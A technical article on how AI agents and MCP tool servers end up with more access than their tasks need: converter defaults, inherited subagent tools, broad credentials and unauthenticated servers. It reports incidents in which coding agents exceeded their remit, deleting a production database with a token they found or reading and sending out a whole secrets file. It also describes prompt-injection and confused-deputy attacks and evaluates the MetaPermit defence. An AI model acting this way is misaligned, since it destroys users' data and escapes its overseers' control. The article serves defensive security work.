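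An approved tool might reach an endpoint that isn't on the list. Suppose `look_up_order` fetches `/orders/{number}` and accepts any text as the number. If the model supplies `../admin/customers`, software that treats the two dots as "go up one level" could send the request to `/admin/customers`. FastMCP (2026), another converter, began rejecting such values in October. Tadata's code inserts the value into the address without a comparable check. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on how the rest of the software handles the dots, so it is worth testing.

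The main drawback of an inclusion list is upkeep. Someone has to edit it for each new tool, and renaming an endpoint breaks its entry. The names may also change unexpectedly. If a developer doesn't choose an operation ID, FastAPI generates one from details such as the function's name and the endpoint's address, for example `read_user_users__user_id__get`. Moving the endpoint to a new address then changes the name, and the tool disappears. Choosing explicit operation IDs avoids this problem.

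Listing the endpoints an agent should have takes very little work for an assistant with two tools. It takes more for an internal agent that is meant to use most of a large service, and a team may be tempted to go back to listing exclusions, but if nobody has time to write down which endpoints the agent should have, probably nobody has reviewed them all.

### Endpoints that stay hidden until tagged

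FastMCP, a widely used Python framework for building MCP servers, can convert a FastAPI service or any OpenAPI description into tools. Like FastAPI-MCP, it turns every endpoint into a tool unless the developer supplies other rules, according to FastMCP's documentation. The project recommends conversion for prototypes but advises against using it to give models a copy of a whole API, mainly because models perform better with fewer, purpose-built tools.

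Its filtering works differently, though. The developer writes an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches an endpoint decides what happens to it. FastMCP applies its default rule last, so an endpoint that matches none of the developer's rules becomes a tool. To prevent this, the developer can end the list with a rule that excludes everything:

```python
route_maps = [
    RouteMap(tags={"exposed"}, mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL),
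    RouteMap(mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE),   # all remaining endpoints
]
```

ShopVirge, the software behind a set of online shops, uses this arrangement. According to ShopVirge's *MCP server*, the model can't see an endpoint until a developer gives it the tag `AgentTag.EXPOSED`. The tag has no other purpose, so nobody is likely to add it just to tidy up a documentation page. The twenty endpoints that have it let a model list, read, create, update and delete products, categories, tags and attributes. Orders, accounts, prices and payments are available only through the ordinary web service.

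ShopVirge's MCP server is also off unless an operator turns it on, and the API keys ShopVirge issues for language-model applications work only on endpoints with the tag. The other endpoints require a different kind of login, so someone who stole a key couldn't use it to call them.

To add a tool, the developer tags the endpoint, gives it an operation ID and, if API keys should work on it, changes its login check. The developer then raises the application's version number, regenerates a stored copy of the OpenAPI description and adds the tool's name to the list that an automated test expects. This is a fair amount of work for one tool, but someone who added the tag by mistake would probably find out when the test failed.

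A reviewer of a FastMCP project should check that the final exclusion rule is still there, because without it every untagged endpoint becomes a tool. The reviewer should also look for a `route_map_fn`, a function that FastMCP calls for every endpoint after applying the rules, because it can turn an excluded endpoint back into a tool.

### Whether the original permission checks still apply

A bad filter matters less if the endpoints check permissions themselves. If `purge_customers` refuses everyone except administrators, a customer's assistant can call it but will only get an error. Whether this protection still works after conversion depends on the converter.

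The differences are clearest among packages for Django, another Python web framework. Developers often build Django APIs with an add-on, Django REST Framework, in which a class known as a ViewSet groups the endpoints for one kind of record. At least three packages turn these endpoints into tools: Django MCP, Django REST Framework MCP and Smart GTS's *Django MCP Server*. Their defaults compare with those of the FastAPI converters as follows:

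| Converter | What becomes a tool | How to narrow it | Endpoint's own permission checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI-MCP (Tadata) | Every endpoint | Include or exclude by operation ID or tag | Run, using the caller's authorization header |
| FastMCP | Every endpoint | Ordered rules, ideally ending with a general exclusion | Run, using credentials the developer gave the server |
| Django MCP | Every endpoint with `autodiscover()` | Register chosen ViewSets instead | Run |
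| Django REST Framework MCP | All standard actions of each ViewSet the developer marks | List the wanted actions | Run, unless a setting bypasses them |
| Django MCP Server (Smart GTS) | Only the operations the developer publishes | Publish fewer | Off |

FastAPI-MCP sends each call through the web service, so any login check in the endpoint's code still runs. But it sends the call from inside the application, which can bypass protection outside the application. Suppose the shop's outer web server blocks public requests to addresses that begin with `/admin`, and the endpoints at those addresses have no checks of their own. The outer server would receive only a request to `/mcp` and let it through. FastAPI-MCP would then call the administrative endpoint directly.

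With FastMCP, the endpoint's check runs but may test the wrong identity. FastMCP doesn't pass on the caller's login headers, so the web service receives whatever credentials the developer set for the server. If the developer used a staff login, every customer would pass a check meant to let only staff issue refunds.

FastMCP (2026) stopped callers' login headers from leaking to converted services in version 3.0.2, released on 22 February. The change protects callers whose credentials should never have reached those services. But some projects had relied on the forwarding, including ShopVirge, whose documentation describes how version 2.14 passed each caller's credentials to the endpoint. After upgrading, such a team might find that the web service rejects its calls. The quickest repair would be to give the server one fixed login, but every caller would then have the same rights.

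Of the three Django packages, Smart GTS's has the safest way to choose tools but handles permissions in the riskiest way. A developer publishes each operation separately, which amounts to an inclusion list. But the package turns off the operation's own login and permission checks and leaves them to the MCP server, which doesn't require a login by default. With the default settings, if a developer publishes a delete operation that only administrators can use on the website, anyone who can reach the MCP server can use it.

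Django MCP keeps the permission checks, but it too runs without authentication by default, according to its *Security Guide*. An endpoint that requires a login will therefore refuse anonymous callers, but anyone can call an endpoint that has no permission rule.

Registering a single ViewSet can also expose more than a developer expects. In Django MCP's example, one ViewSet for customer records produces six tools, including one that deletes customers. If the ViewSet has extra operations, such as a bulk export, the package makes tools from those too. Django REST Framework MCP makes tools from extra operations only if a developer marks each one.

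### Surplus tools from other people's servers

Developers who never convert an API can still have this problem when they connect to someone else's server. Suppose the shop's parcel company offers an MCP server with `track_parcel`, `redirect_parcel` and `cancel_shipment`. The assistant needs only the first, but many applications enable every tool a server offers unless someone lists which ones to enable.

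GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, for example, lets users define custom agents, each with an optional `tools` setting. According to GitHub's *Custom agents configuration*, leaving out the setting enables all available tools, including those from MCP servers. GitHub's guide to MCP for Copilot's cloud agent says the agent has no access to write tools by default, but warns that some servers contain them and tells users to review what a server offers.

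An error in a tool list can lead someone to remove the restriction. Ember, an agent in a public collection of Copilot agents, had a `tools` list containing names Copilot didn't recognise. Copilot ignored those names without a warning, which left Ember with no tools. GitHub's *fix* deleted the list, which gave Ember all of them. According to the commit message, this is right for a general-purpose agent, and it may be. But the original list named only a few abilities, such as running terminal commands and fetching web pages, and correcting the names would have kept Ember closer to those.

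The tools can also change after the shop has approved a server, because MCP allows a server to alter its list of tools. The parcel company might add `change_delivery_address` next year. If it generated its server with a converter's default settings, the new tool could appear because a programmer added an endpoint. If the shop's application enables every tool it receives, the assistant could then redirect customers' parcels even though nobody at either company decided that it should.

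An inclusion list in the shop's application prevents this, since the new name isn't on it. The list doesn't help if the parcel company keeps the name `track_parcel` but changes what the tool does. If the shop runs the server on its own machine, it can stay on one version and review each upgrade. A remote server can change between one customer's question and the next, so the shop has to keep comparing the current tools with the ones it approved.

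### Subagents that inherit every tool

Some agents hand part of their work to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions. Developers often create subagents for narrow jobs, such as summarising a document, and can easily overlook that a subagent may have more access than its job needs.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents if the developer sets neither a `tools` list nor a `disallowedTools` list, according to Anthropic's documentation. The same default applies in Anthropic's kit for building other agents. If the shop used that kit for a subagent that summarises product reviews, and the main agent could issue refunds, the subagent could well have the refund tool too. Anyone can write a review, so an attacker could put a prompt injection in one to try to make the subagent issue refunds.

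A `tools` list limits the subagent to the tools it names, except that turning on the subagent's memory feature also gives it tools for reading, writing and editing files. A subagent whose list contains only a search tool can therefore still change files if memory is on.

`disallowedTools` is an exclusion list, so if it names tools individually, it won't block any that are added later. It can also exclude a whole server with a pattern such as `mcp__parcels__*`, which should cover tools the server adds in future.

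These products combine inclusion and exclusion lists differently, so developers who use several of them have to remember which rule applies. Claude Code removes a tool that appears in both lists, so adding an exclusion can only reduce the subagent's access. In FastAPI-MCP, adding an exclusion alongside an inclusion list can increase the number of tools from two to ten.

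## Credentials that allow more than the task needs

The shop's developer can give the assistant only the two tools it needs and still give it far too much access. When `look_up_order` runs, it logs in to the order database with an identity, such as an account or a key, and the database checks that identity's permissions before returning data. Those permissions determine how much access the assistant actually has, but they don't appear in any list of tools.

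Developers tend to choose broad credentials because a missing permission stops a tool from working, and the quickest fix is often a key with every permission.

### Measuring the excess

The simplest measure of excess permission is the number of operations an identity may perform minus the number its task needs. Suppose the account behind the assistant's two tools may perform 40 operations and the tools need three of them. The excess is 37 operations, or 92.5% of what the shop granted:

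excess ratio = (granted − needed) ÷ granted = (40 − 3) ÷ 40 = 92.5%

This ratio is useful for following one account over time, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the account could do. Compare three accounts the shop might have used:

| Account | Granted | Needed | Excess | What the excess allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 37 (92.5%) | Reading product descriptions and other public data |
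| B | 4 | 3 | 1 (25%) | Deleting the database |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 (0%) | Nothing by this count, but every operation works on all customers' orders |

Account B is much more dangerous than account A, although B's ratio is lower. Account C looks perfect only because the count ignores which resources each operation can reach. If the shop has 10,000 customers and each conversation concerns one of them, account C can reach 10,000 times as many customers' records as any conversation needs. Counting each operation on each resource separately is more accurate. Whichever count auditors use, they should also list the surplus operations that could destroy data or send it elsewhere.

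Working out what the task needs is harder. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends comparing an agent's permissions with its activity logs and using an analysis program to propose a narrower set. But the logs may miss an operation the agent needs only once a year, and they include anything the model did by mistake, so someone who understands the task has to check the proposal. AWS also recommends setting a limit on each agent's permissions that still applies if someone later widens them.

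### Shared accounts and administrator keys

A service account is a login for a program. Suppose the shop's website, its nightly clean-up job and its support assistant all use the same one. The website has to change prices and the clean-up job has to delete old orders, so the account can do both, and the assistant's tools have both permissions too. Whenever a colleague adds a permission for one program, the other two get it as well. The database log also records the same name for all three, so it is hard to tell which of them deleted something. Giving the assistant its own account solves both problems.

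An administrator's key behind a "read" tool is hard to spot because the tool's name can be accurate. A developer might write a `read_orders` tool whose code only reads, but paste in the administrator's key they had been using for testing. If the tool accepted open-ended queries or had a flaw in its code, the model could delete orders. With a read-only account, the database would block the deletion.

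Even a well-chosen account has to cover every customer's orders, since any customer may start a chat. The code has to supply the remaining limit:

```python
def look_up_order(number, session):     # the model supplies only the number
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?",
        (number, session.customer_id))
```

The customer's identity comes from the website's login, so nothing the model writes can change it. If `customer_id` were one of the tool's arguments, a customer might see someone else's order just by claiming to be that person.

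### Tokens that an agent finds on the machine

An agent that can run commands can also use credentials that nobody attached to a tool. A token (a string of characters that works like a password for programs) is often stored in a configuration file or an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to programs. If the agent can read the token, it can do anything the token permits.

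PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments, lost its production database in April 2026, at least for a while, because a credential allowed more than the task needed. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

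According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to call `volumeDelete`. The token was account-wide, the broadest kind Railway offers, so it covered every project in every workspace the user belonged to. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

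Railway's programming interface deleted the data immediately, while deletions made through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

A token confined to another project would have prevented this deletion. But as Abdelwahab describes them, workspace and project tokens are restricted to a workspace or project, not to particular operations, so a token for the production project would probably have allowed the deletion too. The delay would have helped whichever token was used, because it makes the most harmful operation reversible.

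Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. He adds that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This seems too strong, because an agent that also has a terminal could bypass the MCP server by using an older token left on the machine.

An agent can also read far more secrets than its task requires. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported two cases from NordLayer, a network security company. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding agent to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the agent to a configuration file to get one access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent read the whole file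 in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to the external company that ran the model.

When the agent later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. The engineer could have prevented most of this by keeping the GitLab token in its own file. An even better option would have been to give the agent a tool that fetches the changes and keeps the token out of the model's input.

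In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation system, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The company had restricted one connection but still let the employee create tokens that bypassed it. The employee chose the workaround, so the access was accidental only from the point of view of whoever had set the restriction.

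NordLayer found both cases with a product it sells for monitoring AI use, and it didn't name the companies. The cases therefore don't show how common such leaks are, though the first required nothing more unusual than a file with several secrets in it.

Counts from public code suggest that many developers leave secrets where agents work. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and selects "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of this file on GitHub, including a database vendor's administrator-level cloud key. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on GitHub and verified that 2,117 were valid. Both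 companies counted only secrets in files that developers had published by mistake, but an agent on a developer's machine can often read such files even if they are never published.

### Default roles on cloud platforms

Cloud providers offer services that run agents for their customers. Each agent needs a role, which is an identity with a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account. Some services create this role automatically. The provider can't predict what a particular agent will need, so the default role tends to cover whatever any agent might need.

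AWS has a starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. In the toolkit's documentation, AWS advertises that "One command creates everything you need", including the role that gives an agent its permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this role and found that many of its permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the account. An agent with this role could read any other agent's stored conversations if it knew the identifier for that agent's memory. It could also download the packaged software of any other agent, or of unrelated programs.

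These permissions were more dangerous together. Unit 42's researchers used one agent's role to download another agent's software and found the memory identifier in a file inside it. An attacker who took over the first agent could then have read the second agent's conversations or planted false ones. An auditor who counted only types of operation could have missed this, because an agent needs to read a memory, and the permission was too broad only because an asterisk extended it to all memories.

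The role could also start any other agent in the account and run code in any of its code interpreters, which have roles of their own. An agent with modest permissions could therefore act through one with greater permissions. To find everything the first agent can do, an auditor has to follow these links and include what the other roles can do.

Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Unit 42 doesn't mention any change to the roles, so a team that accepts the defaults and misses the warning may well still get overly broad permissions.

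Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar default in Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's equivalent service, which ran each agent under an account that Google created and managed. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested this account's credentials from the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can look up its identity. With these credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and some of Google's private software.

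The researchers had built this agent to be malicious. An ordinary agent could do the same only if one of its tools could run code or request any web address, so an agent limited to the shop's two functions would be much safer under the same account. Google has since changed how developers deploy these agents and documented the accounts more clearly. It recommends that customers supply their own account with only the permissions the agent needs. But Google doesn't seem to regard broad defaults as a flaw. When the security company XM Cyber reported ways to hijack the managed accounts in Vertex AI, Google answered that the services were "working as intended".

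### The builder's credentials in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents with little or no code. Microsoft calls the people who build these agents makers, and many of them are not programmers. A maker can let a tool sign in with the maker's own account, and the tool then runs with that account's permissions for everyone who uses the agent.

Suppose the shop's finance manager builds an agent so that colleagues can ask whether an invoice has been paid. The manager adds a tool that connects to the accounting system, selects "maker-provided credentials", signs in once and shares the agent with the whole company. When a warehouse worker asks about an invoice, the agent sends the request under the manager's account. The accounting system checks the manager's permissions and returns the answer. If the tool can also fetch salaries or approve payments, the worker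 can ask for those too, even though the accounting system would have rejected the same requests from the worker's own account.

Makers sometimes choose this arrangement for understandable reasons. Duffy (2026), in *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, describes an agent that answered questions from ServiceNow data. Duffy's colleagues had no ServiceNow accounts, so they couldn't use the agent when it asked them to sign in. Duffy solved this by switching the tool to maker-provided credentials. Duffy's access was read-only, so colleagues couldn't change records through the agent, but they could potentially see anything that the tool could fetch and Duffy could read.

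Microsoft recommends maker credentials only for low-risk tools, such as one that fetches a weather forecast, and user credentials where access to the data is restricted. Its Defender team lists maker credentials among ten common Copilot Studio misconfigurations. Microsoft says that tools use the end user's credentials unless the maker changes the setting, which triggers a warning, but it also says that maker credentials are "the default setting of certain tools". An auditor should therefore check each tool separately.

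Administrators can forbid maker credentials with a control that is off by default. A notice reproduced by the IT company itelio gave the control's general release date as 25 August 2026. Microsoft warns that once the control is on, every tool in the affected environment immediately requires the user to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because no user is present. A company with such agents could keep them in a separate environment and give each one an account with only the permissions it needs.

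### The confused deputy

The finance manager's agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with high permissions that misuses them on behalf of someone with low ones. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage in a billing file that customers had no permission to change.

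A customer could name the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler was allowed to write to that file. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, traces the mistake to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write to some files because the customer could, and to the billing file because of its own role. When it opened a file, nothing indicated which authority it was using.

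The accounting system has the same flaw when it checks the manager's permissions but answers the warehouse worker. Using the end user's credentials for each request fixes this, because the request then has only that person's authority. The compiler needed access to the billing file for its own work, while the agent has the manager's full rights mainly because that was convenient.

With language models, the person giving the instructions may not be a user. If an invoice contains a prompt injection, its sender could try to make the agent act with the permissions of whoever opens it. End-user credentials limit the damage if a warehouse worker opens the invoice, but they help very little if the finance manager does.

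### Checking each call with MetaPermit

Ordinary permissions can't always separate a legitimate call from a harmful one. An assistant that pays people on its user's behalf needs permission to send money, and an attacker could use the same permission. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking every call against the user's request just before the tool runs.

In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. The agent reads her list of transactions, where an attacker named Eve has left a note telling it to send the money to Eve. For each call the agent proposes, MetaPermit asks a language model five questions with fixed sets of answers:

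| Question | Possible answers | Payment to Eve | Refund to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false | true | true |
| Is the user's goal clear? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear | clear |
| Is the action risky? | high, low | high | high |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct | direct |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned | misaligned | aligned |

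Ordinary code then checks a fixed list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches. One rule denies any call whose arguments are misaligned, so the payment to Eve fails. A later rule allows a clear request that needs the tool, so Bob gets the refund. If no rule matches, or the model's answers are unreadable, the code denies the call. It also returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can correct the call and try again.

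With this design, an attacker has to get an acceptable combination of answers, not just persuade a model to answer "allow". The rules stay the same for every task, and an auditor can see which answer led to each decision.

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit in simulated workplaces, banks, shops and other settings, with 7,545 attack cases for each model. With Qwen3-235B, an open model, attacks succeeded in 26.49% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. With MiniMax-M2.7, the benchmark's automatic checks counted attacks as successful in 2.85% of cases without a defence and 0.08% (six cases) with MetaPermit. The researchers examined those six cases and found that the model had only mentioned the attacker's text while rejecting it.

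In another test, MetaPermit received 95 malicious calls directly, together with injected text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. It blocked all 95. The paper states that text from outside can't affect the answers to the first two of the five questions, because they depend only on the user's request. But in the experiments, a single prompt produced all five answers, and that prompt also contained earlier tool results. With the injected text, the answer to the first question changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% of calls, and the answer to the second in 1.1%. Some of this may be random variation, but a designer who wants the stated protection should ask those two questions in a separate prompt.

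MetaPermit's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. During attacks, Qwen3-235B finished 62.37% of users' tasks without a defence and 50.13% with MetaPermit. Two rival defences did worse, at about 42%. Most of MetaPermit's losses came from open-ended tasks. In the shopping tasks, for example, completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33%. Part of the fall is probably because some of these tasks require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties, while MetaPermit treats any argument that comes from retrieved text as suspect.

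MetaPermit's decisions also vary between runs with identical inputs. In a test that ran 50 queries 20 times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly whether to allow the call. The paper describes this as "31% more consistent", but more than half of the queries still got different verdicts. MetaPermit also needs an extra model call for nearly every tool call, which adds delay and expense.

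These experiments tested attacks, so they don't show how often MetaPermit would stop an agent's own mistake, such as the deletion at PocketOS. MetaPermit also leaves the credential unchanged, so a call it wrongly allows runs with all of the credential's permissions. For the shop's assistant, a database account that can't delete orders is cheaper and blocks those deletions every time. A check like MetaPermit makes more sense for an assistant like Alice's, which must be able to pay anyone she names.

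## Tool servers open to callers they were not meant for

Suppose the shop's developer moves `look_up_order` and `create_return` into an MCP server so that several of the shop's programs can use them. The server offers only those two tools, and its database account can do nothing else. It can still be too open if the developer doesn't restrict who may call it. If the server answers any program that connects, a stranger can look up orders and create returns, either through an agent or by typing the requests by hand.

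### Which programs can reach a server

A server that accepts connections over a network listens at an address, which the developer either chooses or leaves to a default:

```python
server.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=8000)   # this machine only
server.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=8000)     # every network interface
```

A server listening on 127.0.0.1 (localhost, or loopback) accepts connections only from the same machine. A server listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every network the machine has joined, and `::` does the same for IPv6.

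Developers often have a good reason to choose the wider setting. For example, if a server runs in a container (an isolated environment for one program) and listens only on 127.0.0.1, nothing outside the container can reach it. Changing the address to 0.0.0.0 fixes this but may also let in callers from other networks.

If the server asks for no credential, its possible callers depend on where and how it runs:

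| How the server runs | Who can call it |
|---|---|
| The host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly | That host |
| On 127.0.0.1 | Any program on the machine, and sometimes a web page open there |
| On 0.0.0.0, on an office laptop | Also other devices on the office network, unless a firewall blocks them |
| On 0.0.0.0, on a cloud machine with an open port | Anyone on the internet |
| On a hosting platform that assigns a public address | Anyone on the internet |

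When the host and the server are on the same machine, direct messages are usually the best choice, because the server then has no network address for anyone else to find.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists network binding failures and improper authentication as separate threats. Checking for both makes sense because a server that requires no login can sit safely behind a firewall for years, then become exposed when someone changes the firewall.

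### Every caller gets the use of stored credentials

When the assistant calls `look_up_order`, the server logs in to the database with a stored password, which the caller neither sees nor needs. If the server doesn't check its callers, any of them can use its access to the database. The database can't distinguish one caller from another because every request comes from the same account.

An open server can also undo limits in the code. Earlier, `look_up_order` took the customer's identity from the website's login. A separate server doesn't have that login, so the assistant's application has to send the identity with each call. If anyone can call the server, a stranger can send any customer's identity and see that customer's orders.

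Zhou and colleagues found a real case, now listed as CVE-2025-61510, in which a server gave access to a company's customer relationship management system, which holds customer records and sales history. The company meant the server to be internal but mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company, which they don't name.

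The security company Knostic points out two further risks. If a tool can start cloud machines, a stranger can run up a very large bill. If a tool can read files, a stranger may be able to copy the stored credentials and use them elsewhere. Closing the server would not stop the copied credentials from working, so the owner would also have to replace every credential stored on it.

### A command server on every network interface

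UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source project for agents that operate a computer, includes one MCP server that runs commands and another that reads and writes files. Both used a shared function to start listening. In simplified form, translated into Python, it worked like this:

```python
def start_server(port, host=None, checks=None):
    for check in checks or []:       # no checks given: no login
        install(check)
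    listen(host or "::", port)       # no host given: every interface
```

According to Rapid7's entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-81735, neither server supplied any checks, so callers needed no credential. Anyone who could reach the command server could run any command as the user who had started it. The file server was also open to anyone who could reach it. Rapid7 gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

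Each default could be reasonable in another program. A server that listens on every network interface is fine if it requires a login, and many development tools run without a login on 127.0.0.1. Together the defaults were dangerous, and the problem was easy to miss because both were in a shared package. Someone who reviewed only the command server's own code would have seen a call to start a server, but nothing to show that it would listen on every interface without a login.

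The maintainers changed the default address to 127.0.0.1. Rapid7 doesn't mention a new credential check, so other programs on the machine can probably still run commands through the server. An operator who sets a wider address, for example to use the server in a container, would expose it to the network again.

The package's version number stayed at 1.2.4 after the change, so a team can't tell from the version whether it has the fix. Checking which address the running server listens on is more reliable.

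### Public addresses from hosting platforms

A developer can also make a server public without choosing a network address. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces give each program an address that anyone on the internet can reach without logging in. A developer who uploads a server for a quick test therefore makes it public, and a reviewer who searches the code for `0.0.0.0` may miss it.

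Keeping a tool server's address private is poor protection, because other people can find it even if the developer never shared it. Padilla found candidate servers through code-hosting sites, package registries, public logs of web certificates, and the databases of companies that scan the internet.

Remote-access services can also expose tool servers to unintended callers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a server called `mac-bridge`, which apparently ran on someone's personal laptop and was reachable through Tailscale, a service for connecting private devices. It advertised tools for running shell commands, controlling other applications, and reading and changing the clipboard. Its owner probably wanted remote access to the laptop without giving it to everyone else.

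Many of these servers don't stay up for long. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. But only 9 of the 41 rated critical had disappeared, so the most dangerous ones tended to last longer. A company that looks for its own open servers a few times a year would miss many that were put up for short tests, though it would have a better chance of finding the critical ones.

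### Web pages that reach local servers

Developers often don't require a login for a service that listens only on 127.0.0.1, since only programs on the same machine can connect to it. This is much less safe when an agent with a web browser runs on that machine, because the agent loads pages that strangers wrote.

Microsoft demonstrated the problem with AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, which is an interface for trying out agents built with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. AutoGen Studio had a local control interface that could start MCP servers, and three mistakes let a web page use it.

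One mistake was to rely on the Origin header, in which a browser reports which site a page came from. The control interface accepted only connections that reported localhost. Another mistake was to exempt the interface from AutoGen Studio's general login check. Its developers expected the interface to do its own check, but nobody had written one. A developer who turned on GitHub login would have protected the rest of the application and left the interface open. Finally, the interface let whoever connected supply the command for starting an MCP server, and ran it without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

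In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's browser loaded the page, and a script on it used the control interface to start a program under the developer's account. The attack worked once the model opened the page, without the model following any malicious instructions, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have stopped the script.

Microsoft says that checking the Origin header would refuse a malicious page in a person's browser but accept the same page in an agent's browser on the same machine. It isn't clear why the results would differ, because browsers normally report the site that served the page, whoever is operating them. The header also can't replace a login, because a program that isn't a browser can put anything in it.

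The maintainers fixed the other two mistakes. AutoGen Studio now stores the start command itself, under a random identifier, and refuses connections that give an unknown identifier. The control interface also goes through the general login check, which helps only if the developer has turned on login.

The flaw put few people at risk. Microsoft inspected the AutoGen Studio package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and found that it had never included the control interface. The flaw affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its GitHub code after the interface was added and before the flaw was fixed.

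Microsoft advises developers to require authentication even for local control services, and to run a browsing agent under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine. Isolating the agent seems especially worthwhile because a developer's machine may have many local services, and one without a login is enough to create the risk.

A website can also reach a local server through a visitor's browser. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the site changes the address its name points to, so the browser treats the local server as part of the site. The Model Context Protocol specification's page on network connections, *Streamable HTTP*, therefore requires servers to check the Origin header. It also recommends that local servers listen only on localhost and that all servers authenticate every connection.

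A server can support these checks but leave them off by default. MCP Toolbox for Databases, a server that connects models to databases, had no way to check the host name in a request before version 0.25.0. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* gives this flaw a severity score of 9.4. The new version has settings for permitted hosts and origins, but both allow everything by default to avoid breaking existing installations. A team that upgrades without changing these settings gets only a warning at startup.

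### What the MCP specification requires

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorization determines what that caller may do. MCP's specification handles both mainly through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program receives a token and sends it with each request.

Published accounts disagree about whether MCP requires this. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as the mandatory framework for authentication over the web since March 2025. Censys and Padilla both describe authentication as something the protocol leaves optional. The specification's text supports Censys and Padilla:

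| Version | Status of authorization | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Not part of the core specification | Clients and servers may agree on their own method |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | Optional | Clients must state which server each token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Optional | Prefers a new way for clients to identify themselves |
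| 28 July 2026 (current) | Optional | Tightens checks on who issued a token and discourages automatic registration |

The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that authentication and authorization were not yet part of the core specification. The March 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), added the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." The same sentence appears in the June version, the November version (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, 2025), the current version (Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, 2026), and the working draft of the next version.

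The confusion probably comes from the many requirements that follow this sentence. In March 2025, for example, the specification required "MCP auth implementations" to use OAuth 2.1. That requirement applies only to developers who choose to implement MCP's authorization framework. Zhou and colleagues may have meant that, but a reader could easily conclude that every remote server has to check its callers. A server with no authentication goes against the specification's recommendations but doesn't break a requirement.

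Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several stricter rules for the July 2026 version, but none makes authorization compulsory, so an open server will remain open after an upgrade to the current version.

Some of the framework's rules limit accidental access to servers that use it. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, so a token meant for the shop's parcel company won't work on the shop's order server. Clients should request only the permissions they need.

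But a client may request more permissions than it needs. Under the specification, if the server doesn't specify which permissions an operation requires, the client should request everything on the server's list of supported permissions. This list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. If the shop's developer lists every permission, including refunds, an assistant that only looks up orders could request them all.

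Padilla argues that the missing authentication is structural. MCP's designers first designed it for local servers, which the operating system protects, and the usual quick start for a network server produces one without a login. Padilla compares this with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which also used to accept unauthenticated connections by default, and recommends that MCP's developer kits turn OAuth on unless the developer turns it off.

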